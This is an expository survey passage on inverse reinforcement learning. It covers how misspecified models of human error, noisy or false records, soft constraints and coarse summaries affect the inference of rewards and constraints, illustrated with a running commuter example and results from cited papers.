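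Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version in which a planner with many adjustable parameters starts out noisily rational and then adapts to an agent's systematic errors. Shah and colleagues also considered training the planner on tasks with known rewards. Both approaches depend on a normative assumption, either that people are nearly rational or that they plan the same way across tasks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties.

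Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) instead wrote particular errors into the model and used Bayesian inference to estimate the errors and the preferences together. One of these errors is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward t minutes away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + kt) of its full value. Suppose k is 0.1, a bakery on the river road sells a pastry worth 5, and riding past it brings a benefit worth 8 ten minutes later:

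| Where the commuter is | Value of the pastry | Value of riding past |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes from the bakery | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| At the bakery | 5 | 4 |

The commuter plans to ride past but stops on arrival. This reversal could not happen with the standard model's constant discount factor. A commuter who foresees the temptation to stop might take the ring road to avoid it. The Boltzmann model would treat those trips as random errors, but a model with hyperbolic discounting could be used to interpret them as evidence that the commuter would rather not stop. Such a model can account only for the kinds of error its designer included.

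### The cost of a slightly wrong model

No model of human choice will ever be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the model gets worse. A good fit to the behaviour doesn't show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability can be explained exactly as noisily rational behaviour. For example, the short-sighted commuter's 79, 18 and 4 percent fit the Boltzmann formula perfectly once the observer adds a dislike of the park to the inferred reward.

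In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate ask which errors still allow an observer with unlimited data to recover either the agent's best policy or the correct ranking of all policies. For an observer who uses the Boltzmann model, they prove the following:

| What the observer gets wrong | Best policy | Ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| β | Correct | Correct |
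| The form of the random error, if the best action is still the likeliest | Correct | May be wrong |
| The discount factor | May be wrong | May be wrong |
| The transition probabilities | May be wrong | May be wrong |

An error in β is harmless here because it only rescales the reward. But it can mislead an observer who is inferring constraints, because the strength of the evidence that a park is closed depends heavily on β.

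The second row covers a wide range of behaviour. Suppose the park is the commuter's best route and the river road is second best, but the commuter takes the park on 60% of trips, the ring road on 25% and the river road on 15%. The observer would correctly infer that the park is best but would rank the two roads in the wrong order. The second row doesn't cover a commuter who wrongly believes that the park is closed, because that commuter would not take the best route most often.

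These results apply to an agent that values each action as if it will choose perfectly afterwards. If the agent instead allows for its own later errors, as in the formulas used earlier, the model still tolerates a wrong β but fewer errors of other kinds. The two versions are identical for a single choice, such as the commuter's. A model that assumes the agent always chooses perfectly tolerates no error.

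A ranking of policies can be wrong in only one trivial detail, so Skalse and Abate then measured how large the error is. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, inference cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

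The proof for the discount factor uses potential shaping, which adds reward at one step and takes it back at the next. Suppose the shaping adds 495 to the turn towards the river and subtracts 500 from the ride that follows. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the two changes cancel, because 0.99 × 500 is 495. With a discount factor of 0.98, the subtraction counts for only 490, so the river trip is worth 5 minutes more than before. An observer who assumes 0.99 therefore expects the same behaviour from the original and shaped rewards, even though a commuter who discounts at 0.98 values the river trip differently under each.

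The same problem arises when the observer has the wrong transition probabilities. Suppose the observer thinks that a drawbridge diverts 10% of river trips onto the ring road. A reward that adds 90 to diverted trips and subtracts 10 from the others would then make no difference on average. If the true figure is 20%, the reward adds 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 10 = 10 to the average river trip. A false belief held by the commuter also causes this problem, because the commuter plans with one set of probabilities and the observer interprets the plan with another.

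Both examples work only if the rewards are implausibly large. If no adjustment could exceed 15 minutes, the wrong discount factor would change the value of a river trip by at most 0.15 minutes, and the wrong figure for the bridge would change it by at most 1.7 minutes. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might remove the worst cases, but the observer must be sure that the restriction doesn't also remove the true reward.

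Their result for small errors in the policy itself is worse. They prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, a tiny error can reverse the inferred reward almost completely. For example, one commuter might slightly dislike travel time, at −0.01 per minute, while another slightly enjoys it, at +0.01. With β = 0.5, both take each of the three routes on about a third of trips, and the share for any route differs between them by less than one percentage point. A small error in the model, or a small sample, could make either commuter look like the other. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can make a reward numerically large without strengthening the preferences behind it.

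Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also find that small biases, if chosen to do the most damage, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they identify conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, and support this with simulated and human data. According to Skalse and Abate, the conditions include a single best-fitting reward and, for many of the results, *strong log-concavity*, which means that the fit worsens at some minimum rate as the candidate reward moves away from the best one.

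The commuter's two roads show why that rate matters. With β = 0.5, if the model's error moves the river road's share from 80% to 81%, the road's inferred advantage changes by only 0.13 minutes. Moving the share from 98% to 99% changes it by 1.4 minutes, and moving the share from 99% to 100% makes the inferred advantage infinite. The fit therefore distinguishes well between rewards when the commuter uses both roads often, but poorly when the commuter rarely uses one of them.

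Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have many best-fitting rewards and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, since two tiny rewards can be numerically close yet rank all policies in opposite orders. The two groups' theorems don't contradict each other, because Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for almost any reward, while Hong and colleagues restrict the reward to get a bound. Villin and colleagues also restrict the reward and obtain a similar bound. Their guarantees still hold if the expert deviates from their model, for example because β is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to the reward the expert loses.

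### When a known error is informative

An observer who understands an agent's errors can learn things from them that perfect choice would hide. For example, the commuter's occasional trips on a worse road, made through random error, show how much worse that road is.

Short-sightedness can also help an observer infer the reward. The two rewards in the earlier shaping example differed only in that the second added 5 for turning towards the river and subtracted 5 during the ride, so the choices of a commuter who considers the whole trip can't show which is right. With β = 0.5, a commuter who considers only the turning would choose the river over the ring road on 50% of mornings under the first reward and 92% under the second. An observer who knows the commuter is short-sighted can therefore tell the rewards apart, but the log then contains no information about how the commuter feels during the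 ride.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many kinds of irrationality in randomly generated decision problems and a simulated driving task. When the observer knew the kind and degree of irrationality, some kinds made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier. These differences were much smaller than the loss in accuracy when the observer instead assumed that every agent was Boltzmann-rational.

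In one example from Chan and colleagues, an agent in a grid goes to a reward at the bottom and ignores one at the top. A Boltzmann-rational agent would do this only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. But an agent that looks at most four steps ahead can't see the top reward, so its choice gives no information about which is larger. They also found that a more accurate model of the irrationality reduced the error in the inferred reward, even if the model was still imperfect.

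### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

Instead of modelling an agent's errors, an observer can limit how much reward those errors cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several demonstrators at once, none of whom has to be optimal. For each demonstrator k, someone declares an upper limit ε_k on the shortfall from the best policy. A reward r stays in the feasible set if, for every demonstrator,

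(largest J(π, r) that any policy π achieves) − J(π_k, r) ≤ ε_k.

The limit on the agent's shortfall is a normative assumption, because behaviour alone doesn't show how badly an agent does by its own standards. The commuter falls short by 2.6 minutes if the goal is short trips and by 2.4 minutes if the goal is long ones, so any limit that allows the first goal also allows the second. If the observer knows that the park is closed, the shortfall for short trips drops to 0.6 minutes, and a limit of 1 minute allows only the goal of short trips.

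Several imperfect demonstrators can together reveal a policy better than any of theirs. Suppose a longer journey has two halves, each with a shortcut that saves 3 minutes. One cyclist knows only the first shortcut and another knows only the second, so each takes 3 minutes longer than necessary. Their combined log shows each shortcut on half of the trips, so a Boltzmann model fitted to it would show indifference to the shortcuts. If we assume that each cyclist takes at most 3 minutes longer than necessary, the feasible set allows each shortcut to be worth up to 3 minutes. From this set, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline, here a cyclist who uses neither shortcut. This reward values each shortcut at the full 3 minutes, so the best policy uses both.

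If the declared limits are true, the correct reward stays in the feasible set as new demonstrators shrink it. To measure the remaining error, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues consider the reward in the set under which the truly optimal policy has the largest shortfall. They give two bounds on this shortfall, one of which is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are low.

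The other bound doesn't need any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. It guarantees a shortfall of at most δ if, for every reward that would lead to a larger shortfall, some demonstrator provides evidence against it. That demonstrator's shortfall must be within δ of its declared limit under a correct reward and above that limit under the wrong one. A limit that is too low can exclude the correct reward, while one that is too high may exclude nothing useful. In some constructed cases, the error of two standard methods, maximum-entropy IRL and learning from rankings, stays fixed while the first bound approaches zero.

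They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the trip to a goal. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The table shows the optimal policy's average shortfall under the inferred reward:

| Test and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
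|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more telling because none of the demonstrators was close to optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved. It assigns high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and 19 of the 20 did the wrong thing for any given portal.

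To test a version for larger problems, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculation tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. With the feasible-set method, the trained model preferred a fully correct solution to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

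The main practical difficulty is finding the limits. In the grid tests, the researchers simply set them all to 0.1. They suggest starting with generous limits when nobody knows how imperfect the demonstrators are, then tightening the limits while checking the results on separate data. That check requires some independent way to recognise good behaviour.

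## Errors in the record of behaviour

On the eleventh working day, the commuter's phone logs a trip through the park. This may be a *recording error*, in which the data misreport what the agent did. In that case, the commuter rode along the river as usual and the phone placed the trip on the wrong path. Or the commuter may really have ridden through the park, whether by mistake, in breach of a by-law, or because the park was open all along.

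The difference matters for prediction, because a commuter who makes a choice error may make it again tomorrow, while a faulty phone has no effect on where anyone rides. But one log often can't tell the two apart. Suppose that over a long period 2% of the entries are park trips, and the rest divide between the river and ring roads at 82 to 18. With β = 0.5, all three explanations below predict exactly these shares, and only other evidence separates them:

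| Explanation | Park entries on ordinary mornings | Park entries when both roads take 30 minutes | Camera at the park gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park closed, and the phone logs 2% of road trips as park trips | 2% | 2% | Never films the commuter |
| By-law that the commuter breaks one morning in fifty | 2% | Probably more | Films the commuter |
| Dislike of the park worth 9.4 minutes | 2% | 99% | Films the commuter |

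Many methods don't try to separate the demonstrator's mistakes from measurement error. In *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023) model every recorded action as the best action plus noise, whether the noise comes from an inexpert demonstrator or a poor instrument.

### One false record against a hard constraint

Maximum likelihood constraint inference assigns zero probability to a log if any trip in it breaks the proposed constraint. Ten park-free days made the log about 120,000 times as likely under a closed park as under an open one. The eleventh entry, which records a trip through the park, reduces that ratio to zero, and ten thousand more park-free days would not raise it. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm has the same weakness, because it discards any candidate constraint that a demonstration violates.

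More data makes the problem worse. If the phone logs 2% of road trips as park trips, the chance that no false park trip has ruled out a real closure is 82% after ten days, 13% after 100 days and less than 1% after a working year.

Errors shift the estimate of a numerical limit rather than erasing the limit. Suppose the commuter always rides at exactly 15 km/h because of a speed limit, and the readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h. An observer who assumes that every reading obeys the limit must place it at or above the highest reading, which averages 16.3 km/h for 100 readings and 16.9 km/h for 10,000.

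The observer can correct for this by including the recording error in the model. If the phone logs 2% of road trips as park trips, the eleventh entry has a probability of 2% when the park is closed and 70% when it is open. That entry therefore reduces the evidence for a closure by a factor of about 35, but the full record still favours a closure by about 3,500 to 1. An observer who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a closure would end with odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour.

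The answer depends on the error rate that the observer assumes:

| Assumed rate of false park entries | Evidence for a closure after the eleventh day | Park entries needed to outweigh the ten park-free days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: closure impossible | 1 |
| 0.1% | 175 to 1 | 2 |
| 2% | 3,500 to 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 17,000 to 1 | 6 |

An observer who assumes a high error rate can dismiss almost any violation as a recording error, so the rate needs to be measured independently of the log. Someone could carry the phone along known routes a few hundred times and count the mistakes. Even if the rate is correct, the observer can't tell from the rate alone which entries are false.

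Recording errors can also create a constraint. Suppose the phone loses its signal under the trees and logs every park trip as a river trip. If the park is open, the log should then show 94% river trips and 6% ring trips. The original ten days, with eight river trips and two ring trips, are only 3.3 times as likely under a closure, so nearly all the evidence has gone. If the phone dropped the park trips altogether, an observer with a calendar would at least notice that about seven mornings in ten were missing. (Some records leave out the route by design, which is a different problem.)

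### Noise that shifts the answer

Whether random errors cancel out over a long record depends on which quantity is noisy and how the observer fits the model.

Suppose the commuter keeps drifting 20 cm from the middle of the cycle lane, to one side or the other, and steering back. If x is the drift and u is the correction, the reward is

−w(x − u)² − u²,

where the first term is the cost of staying off centre and the second is the effort of steering. The best correction is w ÷ (1 + w) times the drift. The commuter's true w is 4, so the correction is 80% of the drift, or 16 cm. An observer who knows the form of the reward can work back from the 80% to the 4.

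Now suppose a roadside camera misreads the position by 10 cm, equally often in each direction. A 20 cm drift appears as 30 cm or 10 cm, which is right on average. But the straight line through zero that best fits corrections of 16 cm to these readings has a slope of

(30 × 16 + 10 × 16) ÷ (30² + 10²) = 0.64,

which implies that w is 1.8. The observer concludes that the commuter cares less than half as much about staying central as is really the case, and a longer recording only makes that conclusion firmer. The largest readings have the most influence on the line, and they are the ones in which the camera exaggerated the drift.

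Statisticians call this an *errors-in-variables* problem because the error is in the variable that explains the behaviour. If the camera measured the position correctly but its measurement of the correction was off by 2 cm either way, the same fit would give a slope of 0.8 and the right value of w.

Many inverse methods don't fit the behaviour directly, though. They look for the reward under which the recorded choices come closest to satisfying the conditions for an optimum. In this example the condition is w(x − u) = u, and the observer would choose the w that makes the squared mismatch smallest. This gives a different set of answers:

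| What the camera misreads | w from fitting the corrections | w from fitting the optimality condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| The correction, by 2 cm either way | 4 | 3 |
| The position, by 10 cm either way | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, prove that two published methods of the second kind are *inconsistent*, meaning that their estimates converge to wrong values as the data grow. One method relaxes the KKT conditions and the other relaxes a related condition for equilibrium. Both minimise how far the recorded decisions are from optimal, measured by lost value and broken constraints. But noise shifts the decisions themselves, and a small shift can lose a lot of value in one place and almost none in another. Their predictions can also stay worse than the best the model allows, however much data they have.

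The estimator that Aswani and colleagues propose works like the middle column of the table. For each candidate reward it computes the best decision on each occasion, then measures the squared distance to the recorded decision. They prove that this converges to the true parameters under several conditions:

- The agent's problem is convex, which roughly means that it has no separate local optima. Steering qualifies, but a choice among three routes doesn't.
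- The noise averages zero and is independent of both the circumstances and the true decision. A phone that fails only under trees breaks this condition.
- Different parameter values lead to different decisions in at least some of the circumstances that occur.
- The observer knows the circumstances exactly, so the method would not correct a misread position.

The correction also takes a lot of computation. Efficient algorithms exist for the noiseless problem, but Aswani and colleagues prove that the noisy one is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case quickly. One of their two algorithms searches through the possible parameter values, which is practical for up to four or five parameters.

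Rickenbach and colleagues address the harder case in which the explanatory variables contain errors. Their observer calculates a machine's positions from its recorded controls, so an error in one control also distorts the positions that follow. They estimate the true control sequence and the reward weights together, using Bayesian inference if the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). If the noise distribution is unknown, they use *total least squares*, which looks for the smallest corrections to the data that make the sequence exactly optimal.

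In a bicycle simulation with noise at 5% of the average control, the uncorrected method had an average error of 3.20 in weights whose true values ranged from 3 to 10. The error was almost the same in all ten repetitions, a sign of bias. The corrected method's error was 0.29, rising to 0.98 at 20% noise. The gain was smaller in a model of blood glucose, where correction reduced the error at 5% noise only from 0.12 to 0.09.

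Both corrections are provably consistent only for linear systems with quadratic objectives, linear constraints and zero-mean noise, and only if the solver finds the global optimum. The bicycle and glucose models are nonlinear, so this guarantee doesn't cover their results. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) and *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) continue the research on consistent estimators for nonlinear systems, the second with noisy observations.

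### Treating the true trajectory as hidden

An observer can also treat the record as evidence of an unseen trajectory. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) tested this with two wheeled robots. One patrolled a hallway, and the other, an intruder, hid in a room and had to learn the patrol well enough to reach a goal without being seen. The intruder could rarely see the patroller but could hear it move. Loudness falls with the square of distance, so the intruder could estimate the patroller's distance from each sound and its direction from changes in loudness.

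The simple approach is to pick the likeliest state and action for each sound, string them together and treat the result as a demonstration. This ignores the fact that a robot can't jump from one end of a hallway to the other. Shahryari and Doshi instead keep a probability for every possible trajectory and alternate between two steps, a procedure called *expectation-maximisation*:

1. Using the current guess at the reward, calculate how probable each trajectory is, given the sounds and the way the robot moves. Then average the features of the trajectories, such as the number of turns, using these probabilities as weights.
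2. Find the reward that would produce those average totals, and return to the first step.

There are usually too many trajectories to list, so they sample them at random.

The commuter's eleventh day shows how the two steps affect each other. If the current guess is that the commuter dislikes the park by 10 minutes, real park trips make up 1.5% of all trips. If the phone also logs 2% of road trips as park trips, the entry has a 43% chance of being real. The first step counts it as 0.43 of a park trip in eleven days, or 3.9%, and the second step reduces the estimated dislike to match. This raises the entry's estimated chance of being real, and the steps repeat until the estimated share of real park trips settles at about 7%. But an observer who starts out believing that the park is closed will give the entry no chance of being real, however many times the steps are repeated.

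In simulation, Shahryari and Doshi's method predicted the patrol better than the simple approach, and its advantage grew with the noise. With the physical robots, the intruder succeeded in 7 of 10 runs using the full method, 4 of 10 using the most likely trajectory and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. Ten runs are too few to establish that the full method beats the most likely trajectory. The method also requires the observer to supply an observation model, which gives the probability of each sound for each state and action. This model plays the same role as the phone's error rate.

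### When noise switches a known limit off

Measurement noise can mislead an observer who knows the constraint and is inferring only the reward. Under the KKT conditions, a limit affects a rider's speed only when the rider has reached it. Suppose the observer knows that the limit is 15 km/h, and the commuter rides at the limit but would prefer 20. A noisy speedometer shows 14.9 or 15.1, and has zero chance of showing exactly 15. A method that applies the KKT conditions to these readings therefore concludes that the limit never affects the commuter's speed, and that the commuter rides at about 15 km/h out of preference.

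Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, point out that this happens with probability one under Gaussian noise. A simple fix is to treat readings above the limit as if they were at the limit, but this does nothing for the readings of 14.9. Their own method replaces the on–off push with its average over the noise. For a straight-edged constraint, the push as a share of its full strength is

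Φ((average reading − limit) ÷ σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The push is at half strength when the average reading is exactly at the limit, 16% when it is one standard deviation below and 2% when it is two below. The observer doesn't have to tune the amount of relaxation, because it follows from σ, but does have to know σ.

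They compared the three approaches on simulated systems with ten noisy demonstrations each. The table shows the average error in the inferred weights, whose true values were between 3 and 10, with noise at 5% of the average control:

| System | No adjustment | Readings above the limit treated as at it | Relaxed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Inverted pendulum | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
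| Bicycle | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

With almost no noise, all three approaches recovered the weights nearly perfectly, so the errors in the first column come from noise that an engineer might consider minor. The simple fix did slightly better for the mass on a spring but hardly helped with the pendulum. The paper acknowledges that relaxing the conditions does not remove the errors-in-variables bias, but accepts it on the grounds that it is small when the noise is small.

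### Limits that tolerate a violation

If the constraint is unknown, the observer can look for a soft one, which a single false record can't rule out. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, fix a threshold and learn a cost for each state and action. Their method is a version of the game between a policy and a constraint, in which the policy and the demonstrator should each have an average cost within the threshold.

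For the commuter, a cost of 1 per park trip and a threshold of 0.1 would fit the eleven-day log, which averages 0.09. The constraint remains despite the stray entry, but a learner that obeys it may ride through the park on one morning in ten. If the park is closed and the phone was wrong, the method permits these trips because of a recording error. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 doesn't help much, because the program then has to lower the cost of a park trip to 0.55 to keep the log's average within the threshold, and the learner may still use the park on 9% of mornings.

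Gaurav and colleagues tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid in which moves sometimes slipped in a random direction. The constraint error is the average squared difference between the true and learned costs, and the behaviour mismatch measures how differently the learner and the demonstrator used the grid:

| Chance of slipping | Constraint error | Behaviour mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
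| 10% | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 1.29 |

Gaurav and colleagues found that a little slipping improved the learned constraint, which they attribute to the agent visiting more of the grid. The mismatch in behaviour grew steadily as slipping increased. But the demonstrations recorded every slip correctly, so the experiment tests how well the method tolerates a random environment, not a faulty record. If the demonstrations are poor, they expect the method to learn a different constraint that makes those demonstrations look optimal.

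### What the benchmark measured

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods on simulated robots with limits on their position. They inferred a constraint with each method, trained a robot to obey it and counted how often the robot broke the true limit. Even with clean demonstrations, two of the methods led to violations in 40% and 47% of test runs with the half-cheetah, while the other two led to none.

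They then added random actions while generating the demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a real violation. As this share rose, the trained robots broke the limit more often and earned less reward. Performance fell most for two methods that learn to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. A maximum-entropy method developed from Scobee and Sastry's was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

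In Scobee and Sastry's original method, a single observed violation rules out a constraint. The newer version replaces the strict yes or no with a degree of permission between 0 and 1, and multiplies each trajectory's weight by the permissions along it. If the park's permission is 0.02, the model predicts that the commuter will use it on about 4% of mornings, so one park entry is unlikely but possible. In this case, multiplying the park's weight by 0.02 has exactly the same effect as a dislike of the park worth 7.8 minutes. The method is robust to violations because it treats the ban as a finite penalty, which a large enough saving in time can outweigh.

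In a separate test, Liu, Luo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the robots' movements. The methods generally kept working until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. Moderate noise sometimes reduced violations, because it led two of the methods to infer stricter constraints.

The record was accurate in both tests. The random actions were choice errors and the random movements were part of the environment, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the methods would work if a phone logged trips on the wrong path. The 2025 experiments on relaxed optimality conditions did corrupt the measurements, but the limits were known and only the reward weights had to be inferred. The later survey by Liu and colleagues classifies constraint-inference methods by whether the environment is random and how much of it the demonstrations cover, but not by whether the records are accurate.

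## When only totals, averages or durations are recorded

A record can be accurate and still leave out most of what the agent did. Suppose the commuter's phone keeps only the duration of each trip, not the map. After ten days it shows eight trips of 12 minutes and two of 15. Each route takes a different time, so an observer can work out each day's route from its duration. But if the phone keeps only the average, 12.6 minutes, the observer can no longer tell whether the commuter ever used the park.

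### From the whole policy to a single number

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski sort inference methods by the kind of record they need. From finest to coarsest, the kinds are roughly these:

| What the observer has | For the commuter |
|---|---|
| The whole policy | The exact probability of each turning at home |
| Exact trajectories | The route taken on each of ten days |
| Feature expectations | Averages of 12.6 minutes and 3 minutes of fumes per trip |
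| Probabilistic states | For each minute, the chance that the commuter was on each road |
| An arbitrary summary | The duration of each trip, or anything else that depends on the route |

*Feature expectations* are the totals of measured properties, such as distance or time, averaged over trajectories. When states are probabilistic, feature expectations are usually calculated from estimates of how often the agent visits each state. Some methods work directly from the visits. For example, *f-IRL* (2020) infers a reward from an expert's distribution over states, or from a distribution that someone specifies.

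The last row covers any *summary function*, a rule that turns a full trajectory into the record the observer sees. The rule can be random, assigning a probability to each possible record. The three rows above are special cases. For exact trajectories, the rule returns the trajectory unchanged.

Full trajectories are often unavailable. Logging a computer user's clicks is much cheaper than tracking their eye movements, and a company that owns the sensors may not let anyone change them. Buildings block cameras and GPS signals. Full paths take up storage and bandwidth, so organisations tend to keep only the figures they expect to need, and few choose those figures with inverse reinforcement learning in mind. Privacy rules may allow an organisation to release only summaries that identify nobody, and some agents hide information deliberately, as poker players do with their cards.

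### What the average leaves open

Over ten days, only two combinations of routes average exactly 12.6 minutes. The commuter actually made eight river trips and two ring trips, but three park trips, three river trips and four ring trips would give the same average. Over a longer period with that average, the park route's share of trips could be anything from 0 to 48%, reaching 48% if the commuter never uses the river road.

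If the park is open, the second combination is much more likely. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 0.5, the probability of a ten-day sequence depends only on its total time, so all sequences that add up to 126 minutes are equally likely. But the second combination can occur in 4,200 orders, and the first in only 45.

Recording only the average weakens the evidence that the park is closed. The separate durations favour a closure by about 120,000 to 1, as the full log did. The average alone favours it by only about 1,300 to 1, because there are now 4,245 ways to produce the record with the park open, instead of 45.

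A second summary can supply information missing from the first. Only the ring road has fumes, and each trip on it involves 15 minutes of exposure, so an average of 3 minutes of fumes per trip means that the commuter took it on 20% of trips. The other trips must then have averaged 12 minutes, so they must all have followed the river. The standard deviation of the durations would also distinguish the two ten-day combinations, since it is 1.2 minutes for the first and 2.1 minutes for the second.

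### When a summary loses nothing

Sometimes the averages contain everything in the trajectories that bears on the reward. Suppose the reward is *linear*, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the measured properties. Let f̄ be the list of their averages over N trips and w the list of weights, each multiplied by β. When the outcome of every action is certain, the Boltzmann model gives

log P(log | w) = N × (w·f̄ − log Z(w)),

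where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible trajectories and f is the list of totals for one trajectory. The records enter this formula only through N and f̄. Two logs with the same number of trips and the same averages therefore support every set of weights equally. The best-fitting weights are those under which the model's averages match the recorded ones.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same model from the opposite direction. They start with the averages and ask which policy to assume when many would produce them. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of these policies. One argument for the principle is that this choice minimises the worst-case prediction loss if an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the averages.

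In a random environment, the entropy should measure only the randomness in the agent's choices, because otherwise the model is biased toward actions with uncertain outcomes. The formula also needs an extra term for luck. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) omits this term because it averages zero and takes a lot of computation.

If the commuter cares only about minutes, the average duration is enough to estimate the weight but not to check the model. In a model with the park closed, an average of 12.6 minutes implies a weight of −0.46 per minute, so the commuter dislikes riding. In a model with the park open, the same average implies a weight of about +0.06, so the commuter slightly enjoys riding and uses the park on 29% of trips. Both models match the average exactly. The separate durations would be evidence against the second model, which gives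 ten days without a park trip only a 3% chance.

Averages can also be insufficient when the reward isn't linear. If the commuter loses pay for every trip over 14 minutes, the first ten-day combination leads to two late arrivals and the second to four, although their average durations are equal.

Whether an average can show that an agent obeyed a constraint depends on what it measures. If a cyclist runs an average of zero red lights per trip, the cyclist never ran one, because a count can't be negative. An average of 0.3 over ten trips might mean one red light on each of three trips or three on a single trip. An average speed of 14 km/h doesn't show that a rider obeyed a limit of 15. A soft constraint limits the average itself, so an observer can check a limit of 3 minutes of fumes per trip from the average alone.

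### Summing over every path that fits

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski study the general problem, in which the summary can take any form. In their motivating example, which is close to the commuter's, Alice can travel to work by several routes with different scenery, and an observer who knows only how long she takes wants to infer which scenery she prefers. People seem able to make such guesses by imagining the trips she might have taken, and the paper's methods work similarly.

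For a candidate reward θ and recorded summaries numbered from 1 to N, the exact likelihood is

L(θ) = product over i of [sum over all paths ξ of P(summary i | ξ) × P(ξ | θ)].

The first factor in the sum is the summary function, which gives the probability that path ξ would produce the recorded summary. If the summary is an exact duration, the function is 1 when the path takes that long and 0 otherwise. The second factor is the probability that an agent with reward θ would follow the path. To calculate it, the observer finds the best policy for θ and multiplies the probabilities of the actions and transitions along the path.

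The commuter's ten-day total requires a sum over 59,049 sequences of routes, which is easy for a computer. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. On a grid with four possible moves, there are about 17 million sequences of 12 moves and about a trillion sequences of 20. If the agent sometimes slips in a random direction, even very roundabout paths have some probability.

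A program can compute the probability of some kinds of summary without listing every path. For example, to find the chance of reaching a goal in exactly 12 steps, it can calculate the probability of being in each cell after one step, then update these probabilities 11 more times. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski don't use such shortcuts because they want a method that works for any summary, but they expect specialised algorithms to use them.

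*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) uses a shortcut of this kind for trajectories with gaps, such as a taxi's route when its GPS signal drops out. The likelihood of a gap is the probability of getting from the last recorded state to the next one. The method finds this by solving a system of linear equations, and the number of systems doesn't grow with the number of gaps. On taxi trips through a network of thousands of road links, it did better than discarding the gaps or filling them with sampled paths. Filling them with too few sampled paths was sometimes worse than discarding them.

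Some records leave out so much that no algorithm can learn anything about the reward from them. If the record shows only that the commuter left home and reached the office, it has a probability of 1 under every reward.

### Simulation in place of the sum

When there is no shortcut, the observer can estimate the sum by simulation, as Kangasrääsiö and Kaski do in their first approximation, a *Monte Carlo* estimate. For each candidate reward, a program finds the best policy, simulates perhaps a thousand paths and averages the probability that each path would produce the recorded summary. The program doesn't have to calculate the probability of any path, because more likely paths turn up more often in the simulation. It also needs only a simulator of the environment, not a table of transition probabilities.

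The estimate becomes unreliable when the recorded value is improbable. If the park is open, an average of exactly 12.6 minutes over ten working days has a probability of 0.023%. A thousand simulated fortnights will usually contain no match and give an estimated likelihood of zero. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest adding a small constant, such as one divided by the number of simulations. With a thousand simulations, that would give 0.1%, about four times the true probability.

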